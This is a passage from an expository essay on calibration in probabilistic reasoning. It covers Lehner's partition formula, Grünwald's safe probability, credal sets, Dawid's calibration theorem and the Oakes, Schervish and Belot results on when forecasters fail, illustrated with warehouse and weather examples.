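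Lehner has a formula for such cases. The system sorts the possible states into cells, so that every state belongs to exactly one cell and the system knows the probability of each cell. Such a sorting is called a *partition*. The degree of belief in a statement q is then

Bel(q) = p(r₁) c(q|r₁) + … + p(rₙ) c(q|rₙ),

where p(rᵢ) is the known probability that the actual state lies in cell rᵢ, and c(q|rᵢ) is the share of the states in that cell in which q is true. The system uses probabilities to choose between cells and counts states inside them. With only one cell, this is pure counting. If every state has its own cell, the degrees of belief are simply the known probabilities.

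Suppose a stands for "the north gate is locked" and b for "the night shift is fully staffed", which gives four possible states. If the system partitions them by a, the two states with a locked gate share a probability of 0.8 and get 0.4 each, and the other two get 0.1 each. The system then believes a to degree 0.8 and b to degree 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. It knows from the staff records that b has a probability of 0.6, but the formula can't use that number with this partition.

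### Why the formula is calibrated

Lehner's paper states that the formula is provably reliable, meaning calibrated in expectation over all statements. It leaves the proof to another article, but we can prove the result by applying the counting argument for possibility ratios to one cell at a time.

Let cell rᵢ contain Nᵢ states. All the statements that are true in exactly k₁ states of the first cell, k₂ of the second, and so on form a family, and each gets the same degree of belief, Σ p(rᵢ) kᵢ/Nᵢ. The family contains every choice of kᵢ of the Nᵢ states in cell rᵢ equally often, so by the same counting as before, if the actual state lies in that cell, a share kᵢ/Nᵢ of the family's statements are true. The actual state lies in cell rᵢ with probability p(rᵢ), so the expected share of true statements is Σ p(rᵢ) kᵢ/Nᵢ, which equals the degree of belief. If several families get the same degree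 X, the expected share is X in each of them and therefore in all of them together.

The argument does not depend on how probable the states within a cell are. These states are interchangeable with respect to the family, so the share of true statements is the same whether the night shift is nearly always complete when the gate is locked or rarely is.

For the partition by a, the sixteen statements are:

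| Degree of belief | Statements | True if the gate is locked | True if it is not | Expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any contradiction | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | b and not a; neither a nor b | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | not a | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | a and b; a and not b | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | b; not b; both or neither; exactly one | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
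| 0.6 | not a, or b; not a, or not b | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | a | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | a or b; a or not b | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | any tautology | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The last column is 0.8 times the share for a locked gate plus 0.2 times the share for an unlocked one, and it always equals the first column. With the formula, the shares can be far off on any single night but are right on average over nights. Pure counting gets them exactly right every night.

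The two statements at 0.4 show how the guarantee works. The true probabilities of "a and b" and "a and not b" must add up to 0.8, because together they cover all the nights with a locked gate. Their average is therefore 0.4, however the gate and the staff are related. But the individual probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.2, and the system would then be wrong by 0.2 about each, in opposite directions. These errors cancel only for users who are equally likely to ask about either statement. This is the same assumption of random queries that pure counting relied on, and it is just as doubtful here.

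The formula also needs correct probabilities for the cells. If the gate is actually locked on only 70% of nights, the share of truths at 0.8 is 0.7 and the share at 0.9 is 0.85. Lehner's *Robust Inference Policies* studies the damage that wrong inputs can do, though it covers accuracy and other ways of combining probabilities. Lehner generated 1,000 random probability distributions over one hypothesis and four pieces of evidence, added random errors to the probabilities, and compared a full Bayesian calculation with a crude method that adds up the strong points for and against. With correct inputs, the Bayesian calculation had an expected Brier score of 0.088 and the crude method 0.166. With errors of up to 0.6 in either direction, the Bayesian score rose to 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, while the crude method scored 0.239. Those errors are enormous, and with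 errors of up to 0.5 the Bayesian calculation was still slightly ahead. For accuracy, then, a system should usually keep using mediocre statistics and discard only very bad ones.

### What the guarantee costs

Lehner's own reason for discarding a probability is calibration. He compares four ways of assigning degrees of belief to a and b when p(a) = 0.8, p(b) = 0.6 and the probability of "a and b" is unknown. The expected error is the sum of the expected squared differences for a and b, which is twice the expected Brier score on these two statements.

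| Belief in a | Belief in b | Expected error on a and b | Reliability over all statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | none guaranteed |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | provable |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | provable |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | precise |

In the first row, a contributes 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and b contributes 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Replacing either probability with 0.5 raises that statement's contribution to 0.25. The second row is the partition by a, the third is the partition by b, and the last is pure counting. The system cannot use both probabilities in one partition, because it would then need the probabilities of all four combinations of truth values for a and b.

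Lehner concludes that a system can always be reliable, but only by ignoring some useful probability information. How much the error rises depends on which probability the system drops. Here it can keep 0.8 and drop 0.6, which is close to 0.5, so the error rises by only 0.01. If p(b) were 0.9, dropping it would raise the error by 0.16.

Over all sixteen statements, the collection for which the guarantee holds, the expected Brier score is 0.1875 for pure counting, 0.185 for the partition by b and 0.165 for the partition by a. Using a known probability thus improves accuracy while keeping calibration, though only in expectation. A system that uses both probabilities, believing "a and b" to degree 0.45 and deriving everything else from the laws of probability, has an expected score of 0.1625, however often a and b really occur together. No system can guarantee a lower expected score, because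 0.1625 is the best possible if the true probability of "a and b" is 0.45. Guaranteed calibration therefore raises the expected score on a randomly chosen statement by 0.0025. The increase is larger for someone who mostly asks about b.

Lehner opens his paper with a case of the same kind. A system receives degrees of belief from two experts. Both are calibrated, and the first tends to give more extreme answers, but nobody knows how far the two rely on the same evidence. If the system repeats what the first expert says, its answers are calibrated. This ignores whatever the second expert knows, but the designer can't be sure that any given method of merging the two opinions would keep the answers calibrated.

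### Whether the answers break the laws of probability

Lehner describes a trade-off in which a system must obey the probability calculus to minimize expected error, but is guaranteed to be reliable only if its judgments do not obey the calculus.

The formula's own values are coherent, because in the partition by a they are sums of the state weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. But they contradict the staff records, since the system believes b to degree 0.5 although it knows that the probability is 0.6. Someone who has read the records could make money on average by betting against the system, but nobody could put together a set of bets that wins whatever happens, as one can against an incoherent system.

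Lehner is right that a coherent system cannot use both known probabilities and keep the guarantee. Suppose such a system believes "a and b" to some degree x. Coherence then fixes its other degrees of belief, including x − 0.4 for "neither a nor b". If the true probability of "a and b" is a little higher than x, the true probability of "neither a nor b" is higher than x − 0.4 by the same amount. To stay calibrated, the system would need another statement that it believes to degree x − 0.4 but whose true probability is lower. Among the sixteen statements, there is one only if x is 0.5 or 0.6. If x is 0.5, however, "a and not b" is the only statement believed to degree 0.3, so no other statement can offset its error. If x is 0.6, the system believes "b and not a" to degree 0, although its true probability may be as high as 0.2.

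An incoherent system can be calibrated in expectation over all sixteen statements with an error of 0.40 on a and b, as in the first row of Lehner's table. One such system starts from the partition by a and changes only two answers, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering "not b" from 0.5 to 0.4. This leaves two statements at 0.5, "both or neither" and "exactly one", and in every case one is true and the other false. At 0.6, b joins two statements whose average probability is 0.6, and its own probability is also 0.6. Likewise, "not b" has probability 0.4 and joins two statements whose average probability is 0.4. The "none guaranteed" in Lehner's first row therefore holds only for coherent systems, and so does his claim that provable reliability requires the formula.

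The system can thus have any two of coherence, agreement with both known probabilities, and guaranteed calibration over all statements, but not all three. Lehner's formula doesn't match one of the known probabilities. The altered system is incoherent, and users may notice. It reports 0.6 for a full night shift, 0.4 for a full shift with the gate locked and 0.1 for a full shift with the gate unlocked. The last two should add up to the first, but they total 0.5.

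### Queries from a known range

The conflict arises because the guarantee must cover all sixteen statements. Lehner concedes that if users asked only about propositions with known probabilities, ignoring those probabilities would make little sense. If the warehouse staff ask only about a and b, a system that answers 0.8 and 0.6 is more accurate and better calibrated than the partition by a, which answers 0.5 for b, which is true on 60% of nights.

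*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) gives a general theory of this idea. It starts from the set of all probability distributions that fit what the system knows. To give definite answers, the system picks a single *pragmatic* distribution, which may well be false. In the simplest case, the pragmatic distribution is *safe* for a quantity if its expected value for that quantity is correct under every distribution in the set. This also covers statements, because a statement can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the expected value of that quantity is the statement's probability.

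A natural choice for the warehouse is to treat a and b as independent, which gives "a and b" a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The next table compares the resulting answers with those of the partition by a and with the true probabilities compatible with the records.

| Statement | Partition by a | Independence | Possible true probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
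| a and b | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| a and not b | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| b and not a | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.2 |
| neither a nor b | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.2 |
| both or neither | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The probability of "a and b" cannot exceed 0.6, because b is true whenever both are. It cannot be below 0.4, because 80% of nights and 60% of nights must overlap on at least 40%. Assuming independence is therefore safe for a and for b, but not for "a and b" or any of the other combinations. It is also safe for the average number of true statements, 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, because averages add up whether or not the statements are connected, but not for the probability that this number is 2. Grünwald distinguishes between being safe for the average of a quantity and being safe for the quantity itself, which requires the right average for everything one can calculate from it.

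He defines calibration in the same terms. Across all the occasions on which the system gives a certain probability, the actual probability must equal the one given, under every distribution in the set. The definition extends to a range of queries if we treat the choice of query as part of what is uncertain. If the range contains only a and b, the independence assumption is calibrated, because each answer is correct by itself. This holds however often the staff ask about the gate or the shift, provided that their choice doesn't depend on the facts. Lehner's guarantee is more fragile in this respect, because it relies on users asking equally often about statements whose errors cancel.

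Grünwald also proved that a system is calibrated exactly when its answers depend only on some summary of its observations and are correct given that summary. The summary can be empty, so a system can ignore all its observations and still be calibrated. In his leading example, an event has a known probability of 0.9, and the decision maker observes something that may be related to it in an unknown way. If she ignores the observation and keeps saying 0.9, her decisions do exactly as well, in expectation, as she predicts. This holds as long as what she stands to gain or lose depends only on the event. If the bets she is offered depend on what she has observed, 0.9 is no longer safe to use.

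The same condition applies to questions. Suppose the warehouse system can see whether the gate is locked but always gives 0.6 as the probability that the night shift is full, which is correct over all nights. If the manager asks only on nights when the gate is unlocked, the true share of full shifts on those nights could be anything from 0 to 1, because they make up only 20% of nights and the records don't show how many of the full shifts fall on them. The answer can be wrong for the nights she asks about whenever her reason for asking is connected with something the system ignores, as with the doctors who ask only about the sickest-looking patients.

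In a statistical example from the same paper, a distribution is reliable for questions about its own intervals but can fail completely on a question about a fixed threshold. The system receives ten measurements of an unknown quantity, with normally distributed errors of known size, and treats the quantity as if it were normally distributed around their average. It can then name an interval to which it gives a probability of 95%. Over many samples, that interval contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever the true value is. Suppose the system is then asked whether the quantity is greater than zero. If the quantity is in fact always below zero, the average will occasionally be high enough by chance for the system to answer with a probability above 0.5, and every such answer will favor the wrong side.

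Checking for safety can also reveal a wrong answer without a full analysis of the problem. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors with equal probability. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Two possible states remain, so counting gives door 1 a probability of 1/2. It would give the same answer whichever door the host opened, but the car is behind door 1 in only a third of all shows, so the answer is too high on average. This check requires no assumption about how the host chooses between two goats. Counting is still precisely calibrated over the two remaining doors, since one of them hides the car, but that doesn't help a contestant who always asks about the door she picked first.

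Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a "safety statement" listing the inferences it supports, but he admits that his theory is currently too complicated for this to become normal practice. For a small query system, the statement could be short. In the warehouse system's case, it would list answers about the gate and about the shift as reliable separately, and note that answers about the two together depend on an assumption nobody has checked. Such a statement isn't enough for Lehner's module, because users may still ask for "a and b" and the module has to answer.

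### Answering with a range

It could tell them "between 0.4 and 0.6". The set of probability distributions that fit a system's knowledge is often called a *credal set*. The lowest and highest probabilities that distributions in the set give an event are the event's lower and upper probabilities, as *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) explains. The last column of the table above shows the ranges between them for the warehouse.

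By reporting ranges, the system can use the two probabilities it knows without assuming a third. If the records are right, the true probability of each statement lies within the range reported for it. Errors on different statements don't have to cancel, so it no longer matters which statements users prefer to ask about, provided that when they ask is unrelated to the facts. Lehner sees a similar advantage when experts disagree. A single number cannot represent what the experts have in common, but if a system's ranges are wide enough to include every expert's probabilities, whatever follows from those ranges is consistent with every expert.

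Calibration is harder to define for a range of probabilities than for a single number, because a wide range can easily contain the true probability. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, proposes a definition for a system that observes something and then reports a set of probabilities for an event. The system is calibrated if each set it reports contains exactly the probabilities that the event could have on the occasions when it reports that set, given what the system knew at the start. Their 2008 conference paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, required only that the reported set contain the true probability, so a system that always reports "between 0 and 1" would count as calibrated.

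The usual way to take account of an observation is *conditioning*, which means keeping only the states that fit the observation and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. With a credal set, we condition every distribution in it. This can widen the range of possible probabilities, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose we know only that an event has a probability of 0.5, and we observe something whose connection with the event is completely unknown. Whatever we observe, conditioning leaves every probability from 0 to 1 possible. The system therefore always reports "between 0 and 1", although the event's probability over all occasions is exactly 0.5, so conditioning isn't calibrated here under the stricter definition.

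Grünwald and Halpern proved that conditioning is calibrated if the credal set meets two requirements. It must be *convex*, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Without convexity, a system might report "either 1/2 or 1/4" after each of two observations, although the overall probability could be 3/8, which is neither. The set must also be *rectangular*. Roughly, any probabilities that are possible after one observation must be possible together with any that are possible after another. The example with 0.5 violates this, because if the event happens more than half the time after one observation, it must happen less than half the time after the other.

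Some uninformative answers are calibrated even under the stricter definition. If b is true exactly when a is true, but nobody knows how often a is true, a system that ignores a and reports "between 0 and 1" for b is calibrated, even though observing a would show whether b is true. Grünwald and Halpern therefore also ask for *sharp* calibration, meaning that no other calibrated rule gives answers that are never wider and sometimes narrower. They proved that for a convex set, every sharply calibrated rule sorts the possible observations into groups and conditions only on which group the observation belongs to. If the set is also rectangular, conditioning on the exact observation is sharply calibrated.

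In the warehouse example, suppose the system sees whether the gate is locked and is then asked about the night shift. If the gate is locked, conditioning gives a range from 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it is unlocked, the range is from 0 to 1. These answers are calibrated, because the two ranges differ and each is exactly right for the nights on which the system gives it. But ignoring the gate, which puts both observations in one group, gives 0.6 every time. This answer is also calibrated and much narrower, so ignoring the gate is the sharply calibrated rule.

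It is unclear whether a user should prefer the 0.6. It does better on sharp calibration because it is correct over all nights, but it may be badly wrong for the manager, who asks only on nights with an unlocked gate. For those nights, "between 0 and 1" is correct. Giving a narrow answer requires assuming more about when people ask, so a designer who cannot predict the queries has some reason to accept the wider one, even though it fails the test for sharpness.

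Wide probability ranges can lead to worse decisions. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which an event has a probability of 2/3 and a person must guess whether it will happen, after seeing an observation that may or may not be relevant. If she ignores the observation and always guesses yes, she is wrong a third of the time. If she conditions on the observation, her probability for the event becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. If she then chooses the action with the best worst case, she will toss a coin and be wrong half the time. She knows before she sees the observation that conditioning on it will lead her to do this.

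They explain the conflict by imagining an opponent who picks the true distribution from the credal set. If he must pick before the observation, he is bound by the 2/3, and her best defence is to ignore the observation. If he can pick after seeing it, he can choose whichever probability hurts her most, so she should toss the coin. When the set is rectangular, her best choice after conditioning is also best beforehand, so the conflict disappears.

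Ranges also widen quickly as questions become more complex. If a system knows that ten statements each have a probability of 0.9 but knows nothing about how they are connected, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Assuming independence would give a single value, 0.35, but nothing the system knows supports that assumption.

Ranges are also harder to evaluate than single probabilities. An evaluator can check whether 40 to 60 percent of the statements given the range 0.4 to 0.6 are true, but this check doesn't reward narrower ranges, and the ordinary Brier score requires a single number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that scoring rules must be adapted to account for every distribution in the set.

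Machine learning researchers have nevertheless adopted credal sets. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes several methods. One runs multiple predictors on the same case and uses their outputs to set lower and upper bounds on the probability of each answer. This range measures how much the predictors disagree. If they have all learned the same mistake, the range can be narrow and still miss the true probability. The warehouse's range from 0.4 to 0.6 has a stronger basis, because it follows by arithmetic from two probabilities that the system knows.

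## A coherent Bayesian who forecasts one event after another

The warehouse system had two probabilities but lacked the one that connects them. A *Bayesian* forecaster has no such gap, because she starts with a *prior*, a coherent set of degrees of belief about every possible sequence of events. She conditions it on each thing she learns. She also gets *feedback*, which means she learns the answer to each query before she has to answer the next. Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster is certain of her own calibration, whichever queries people pick, provided they pick without knowing more than she does. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he traces the work to regular meetings with doctors at the Royal College of Physicians about probabilistic predictions, which led him to wonder when such numbers have any relationship to what one wants to know.

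### Dawid's theorem

His example is a weather forecaster. On the evening before day i, she states fᵢ, her degree of belief that it will rain, given everything she knows by then. Let Yᵢ be 1 if it does rain and 0 if it doesn't. A checker picks some of the days, with ξᵢ = 1 if he picks day i and ξᵢ = 0 if he passes over it. He can decide day by day, using anything the forecaster knows by the evening before, including her forecast, but he can't use Yᵢ. After k days, the number of days he has picked, the share of them with rain, and the average forecast for them are

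νₖ = ξ₁ + … + ξₖ, pₖ = (ξ₁Y₁ + … + ξₖYₖ)/νₖ, πₖ = (ξ₁f₁ + … + ξₖfₖ)/νₖ.

The theorem is that the forecaster gives probability one to the following: if νₖ grows without limit, then pₖ − πₖ tends to 0.

Ordinary calibration is a special case. If the checker picks the days with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31, the average forecast is about 0.3, so the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. She is equally certain that her average forecast will match the frequency of rain on Sundays, on days after a storm, or on days when her forecast has risen three times in a row.

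The proof treats her errors as the winnings in a fair game. By the evening before day i, both ξᵢ and fᵢ are settled, and fᵢ is her expected value for Yᵢ. She therefore expects the error ξᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) to be zero, whatever has happened so far. A running total of such terms is called a *martingale*. Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n before adding it to the total, which is still a martingale. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the nth term has a variance of at most 1/(4n²), and the variance of the total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability one. By a standard lemma on series, if these weighted errors add up to a finite limit, the plain average of the errors, pₖ − πₖ, tends to 0.

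The same reasoning applies to finite records. Over n selected days, the gap between the share of events that occur and the average forecast has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* notes that strong limit laws, by contrast, require countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up just as those of finitely many do. A Bayesian who rejects that assumption must still expect a small gap over any long finite record.

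A coherent Bayesian could not expect to be calibrated without feedback. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and she thinks both equally likely. If nobody shows her the tosses, she coherently answers 0.5 for heads every time, even though she knows that the share of heads will be 0 or 1. After seeing one toss, she would answer 0 or 1 and be right from then on.

### A questioner who knows the past

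The checker can also be a user who decides when to ask. The event can change from day to day, because Dawid allows it to be chosen as the forecaster goes along. The theorem therefore still applies to the user's questions if he asks about a truck today and a scanner tomorrow, and chooses each question in light of all earlier answers.

This removes a weakness of counting possible states, which gave the same answer every afternoon about a truck that left on nine afternoons out of ten. Dawid averages over the occasions when people ask, and a forecaster who learns from feedback can start with a probability of 1/2 and approach 0.9.

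The restriction on the questioner's knowledge matters more here than it does for the weather. Suppose the staff ask whether the north gate is locked only when somebody has seen it swinging. They then know something the system does not, and the probability it calculates from the gate log alone will be too high. A fully coherent system can avoid this mistake because it receives the request before it answers, and must condition on having been asked. To do so, it needs degrees of belief about when people ask and how their reasons for asking are related to the facts. Lehner's designer, who could not foresee the queries, would have trouble supplying these degrees of belief.

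### Checks that find a wrong model

The forecaster's certainty about her calibration comes from her own prior, which can be badly wrong. Dawid's example is a forecaster who believes that it rains each day with the same unknown chance, independently of other days, and who initially treats all values of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally probable. If it has rained on r of the first n days, her next forecast is

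(r + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule.

If the share of rainy days, r/n, approaches a limit, her forecasts approach it too, so her calibration curve eventually becomes a single point on the diagonal. Only very strange weather lacks a long-run frequency, so the ordinary calibration curve hardly tests her model.

Suppose that each day's weather is the same as the day before with probability 0.8. In the long run it rains on half the days, and her forecasts approach 0.5.

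| Days checked | Average forecast | Share with rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| days after a rainy day | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| days after a dry day | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The checker may pick out the days after a rainy day, because this requires knowing only the previous day's weather. If her model were right, the share of rainy days among them would also be 0.5. The failure makes her forecasts less accurate. Her long-run Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who used the previous day's weather would score 0.16.

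It therefore matters which checks a forecaster has passed. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) argues that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete until one names the class of checks and the conditions under which they apply. Nobody can pass every conceivable check, because for any sequence of weather some rule happens to pick exactly the rainy days, such as a calendar filled in by lucky guesses. Dawid required calibration under every rule that a computer could carry out. There are only countably many such rules, and if countably many events each have probability one, then with probability one they all happen. In the interview, he says he brought in computability for this reason, and that another broad but countable class of rules would have served.

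Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass all these checks must agree in the limit. Suppose both sequences come from computable methods, and one forecast is at least 0.1 higher than the other on infinitely many days. Because the methods are computable, a checker can pick out exactly those days. The proportion of those days with rain can't match both average forecasts, so at least one sequence fails.

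A similar argument shows that passing all the checks doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a forecaster passes, and we compare her with any computable rival who has the same information. We group the days by the pair of numbers they give, rounded finely. In each group, the share of rainy days is close to the first forecaster's number, and no single number has a better Brier score than that share. So the rival can't do better in the long run, apart from the rounding. The systems in the earlier sections could achieve calibration by giving up resolution, but this standard rules out a forecaster who states the base rate when she could have used yesterday's weather to make a better forecast.

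### When her certainty is justified

A coherent forecaster is calibrated if her prior gives some weight to the truth. Suppose she gives 99% to a model in which rain each day is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin, and 1% to a model in which each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. Each match multiplies the odds in favor of the second model by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each change multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the weather matches on forty of the next fifty days, the odds grow by a factor of about 15,000, and the second model's weight rises to 99.4%. After a rainy day, she then gives rain a probability of almost 0.8.

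This holds whichever model is true, provided that the prior gives that model a positive weight w. An event with prior probability ε then has a true probability of at most ε/w, because the true model alone contributes w times the event's true probability to ε. The prior gives long-run miscalibration probability zero, so its true probability is also zero. Dawid extends the conclusion to models with an unknown parameter, such as the chance of rain, provided that the prior covers all the parameter's values and the data eventually determine the right one.

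For a finite record, the guarantee depends on the weight the forecaster's prior gives to the truth. By the bound on the standard deviation, her own probability of a gap above 0.05 over 10,000 selected days is at most 1%. If the truth has a weight of 1/10, the true probability of such a gap is at most 10%. If the weight is 1/1,000, the calculation gives no useful bound, and she needs a longer record.

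Coherence alone does not ensure calibration if the prior leaves out the truth. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is coherent and certain that she is calibrated, but Kadane expected that within days something would happen to which she had given probability zero. A user cannot discover this kind of error by looking for contradictions among the answers. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) studies such checks, which use only the answers and the logical relations between the questions. Incoherence that persists on average proves miscalibration, but these checks cannot detect an error in a coherent belief, however large it is.

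### A bad record that she cannot learn from

Suppose the forecaster finds that over many years it rained on only 20% of the days to which she gave 30%. A user who sees this record can read her next 30% as 20%, but Dawid showed that she can't coherently make the same correction herself. Her 30% for tomorrow is already her degree of belief given everything she knows, including her record, and she can't coherently hold a second degree of belief in the same event on the same information. If her prior made that record a reason to say 20%, she would have reached 20% by conditioning before she announced a forecast.

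In Dawid's example, the forecaster names a temperature each evening that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. Whatever has happened before, her degree of belief that the maximum will exceed it is 1/2, so she treats the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. Suppose that the maximum exceeds her figure on 80 of the first 100 days. Beforehand, she gave 80 or more a probability of less than one in a billion. She may well raise the figure she names for the next day, but her degree of belief that the maximum will exceed the new figure must still be exactly 1/2.

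A coherent forecaster can learn anything her prior allows for, such as the repeating weather that she initially gave a weight of 1%, but she can't conclude that the prior itself was a mistake. Dawid found this hard to accept because of *Cromwell's rule*, which forbids giving probability zero to anything one can't safely ignore. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible one would ignore that possibility. Yet by the theorem, every coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

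Dawid recommended that people treat their own priors like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and modifying or discarding them when their predictions clearly conflict with the facts. Changing the prior this way is incoherent, because the old prior did not provide for the change, and he admitted that nothing guarantees better calibration afterwards.

Kadane saw no paradox. He argued that the forecaster has no reason to change anything, because no finite record determines a limit and her prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record. He also doubted that anyone could have such a prior, since a forecaster would have to list in advance every fact and new meteorological theory that might ever bear on the weather, and decide how each would change her forecasts. This second point weakens his first. If nobody can write down a complete prior,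 any system in use runs on a simplified one, and a terrible record is good evidence that the simplification left out something important.

In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) developed the tentative attitude into a general account of how probabilities relate to facts. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that a theory is scientific if observations could refute it. A theory that gives probability one to an event named in advance is refuted if the event does not happen, and calibration under all computable checks is such an event. Taken literally, the test would require infinitely many observations. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, he conceded that demanding a probability of exactly one is "completely unachievable" in practice, and said he had demanded it because there is a nice theory about it.

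Another test from the 2004 paper works better with finite records. An opponent starts with one dollar and bets against the forecaster at her own odds, never risking more than he has. If her probabilities are right, the chance that he ever multiplies his money by 100 is at most 1 in 100, and likewise for any other factor. Suppose she says 0.5 every day while the weather repeats 80% of the time. Each evening he stakes 60% of his money on a repetition, which multiplies his money by 1.6 if he wins and 0.4 if he loses. The mixed prior's odds shifted by the same factors. After fifty days with forty repetitions, he has about $15,000. A forecaster whose prior includes the repeating weather learns from these days. If her prior excludes it, she loses her money and can't coherently take the loss as a reason to change her mind.

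### An opponent who controls the weather

Dawid had wondered whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence, which would have removed the conflict. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. In his counterexample, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the chance is x + 1/2, and if it is higher, the chance is 1 − x. So a forecast of 0.3 makes the chance 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 makes it 0.2. The chance never equals the forecast, so among the days with a forecast of exactly a, the frequency of rain approaches some number other than a.

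This argument works only if some forecast recurs forever, but a forecaster may never use the same number twice. A simpler opponent avoids this problem by making it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. Forecasts below 1/2 are then too low by more than 1/2, because it always snows on those days, and all other forecasts are too high by at least 1/2, because it never snows on those days. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast never approaches the frequency of snow.

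Against Laplace's rule, this opponent makes it snow on every second day. The first forecast is 1/2, so it doesn't snow. The next is 1/3, so it does. The forecasts continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They settle near 1/2 and it snows on half the days, so a calibration curve with ordinary bins looks perfect. But it snows every time the forecast is below 1/2 and never when it is exactly 1/2. The forecaster also fails the check on days after snow, because it never snows on those days.

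Oakes's result does not contradict Dawid's. A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences on which she is miscalibrated, including every sequence this opponent could produce. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) shows that if she gave Oakes's scenario a positive probability, Dawid's conclusion would be false. Her certainty that she will be calibrated therefore depends on her belief that nobody is choosing the weather in response to her forecasts.

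The opponent is stronger than the questioner in Dawid's theorem, who may choose the days but doesn't know what will happen on them. Someone who can't change the facts can still use the opponent's strategy against a query system if he knows the answers and can predict the system's degrees of belief. He asks about true statements that the system believes to a degree below 1/2 and false ones that it believes to a degree of 1/2 or more. This is easier against a system that makes many mistakes, because he needs a supply of such statements. Forecasters who choose their numbers partly at random can avoid the impossibility result if the opponent has to act before seeing the number drawn.

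### How rare the bad sequences are

Mark Schervish replied to Oakes in the same year that these failures are not limited to a few unusual sequences. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) reports that Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences. There are also uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails, on the days when its forecast is below 1/2 or on the remaining days. Schervish concluded that such failure is as normal as success.

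Dawid answered that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster must still be sparse, since every computable Bayesian gives the set of them probability zero. This follows from his theorem, because each such Bayesian is certain that she will be calibrated, and hence that the actual sequence will not defeat every forecaster. The reply has some force because all these Bayesians agree, however different their priors. They would not agree about the failures of a single forecaster. For example, someone who says 0.5 every day will be miscalibrated if it snows on 90% of days. She gives that outcome probability zero, but someone who says 0.9 every day gives it probability one. Dawid's reply also uses the forecasters' own probabilities to measure their failures, however, and the question is whether those probabilities can be trusted.

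Belot measured the size of the sets in another way, without using probabilities. Topologists regard a set of sequences as negligible, or *meagre*, if it consists of countably many pieces that are each easy to avoid. A piece is easy to avoid if any finite beginning can be extended to a longer finite beginning that no sequence in the piece shares. A property is *typical* if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Belot proved that any given forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences.

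His proof uses a game in which two players build an infinite weather record by taking turns adding any finite number of days. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is calibrated both on the days with forecasts below 1/2 and on the other days. By a known theorem, the set of sequences on which she is calibrated in this sense is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a winning strategy.

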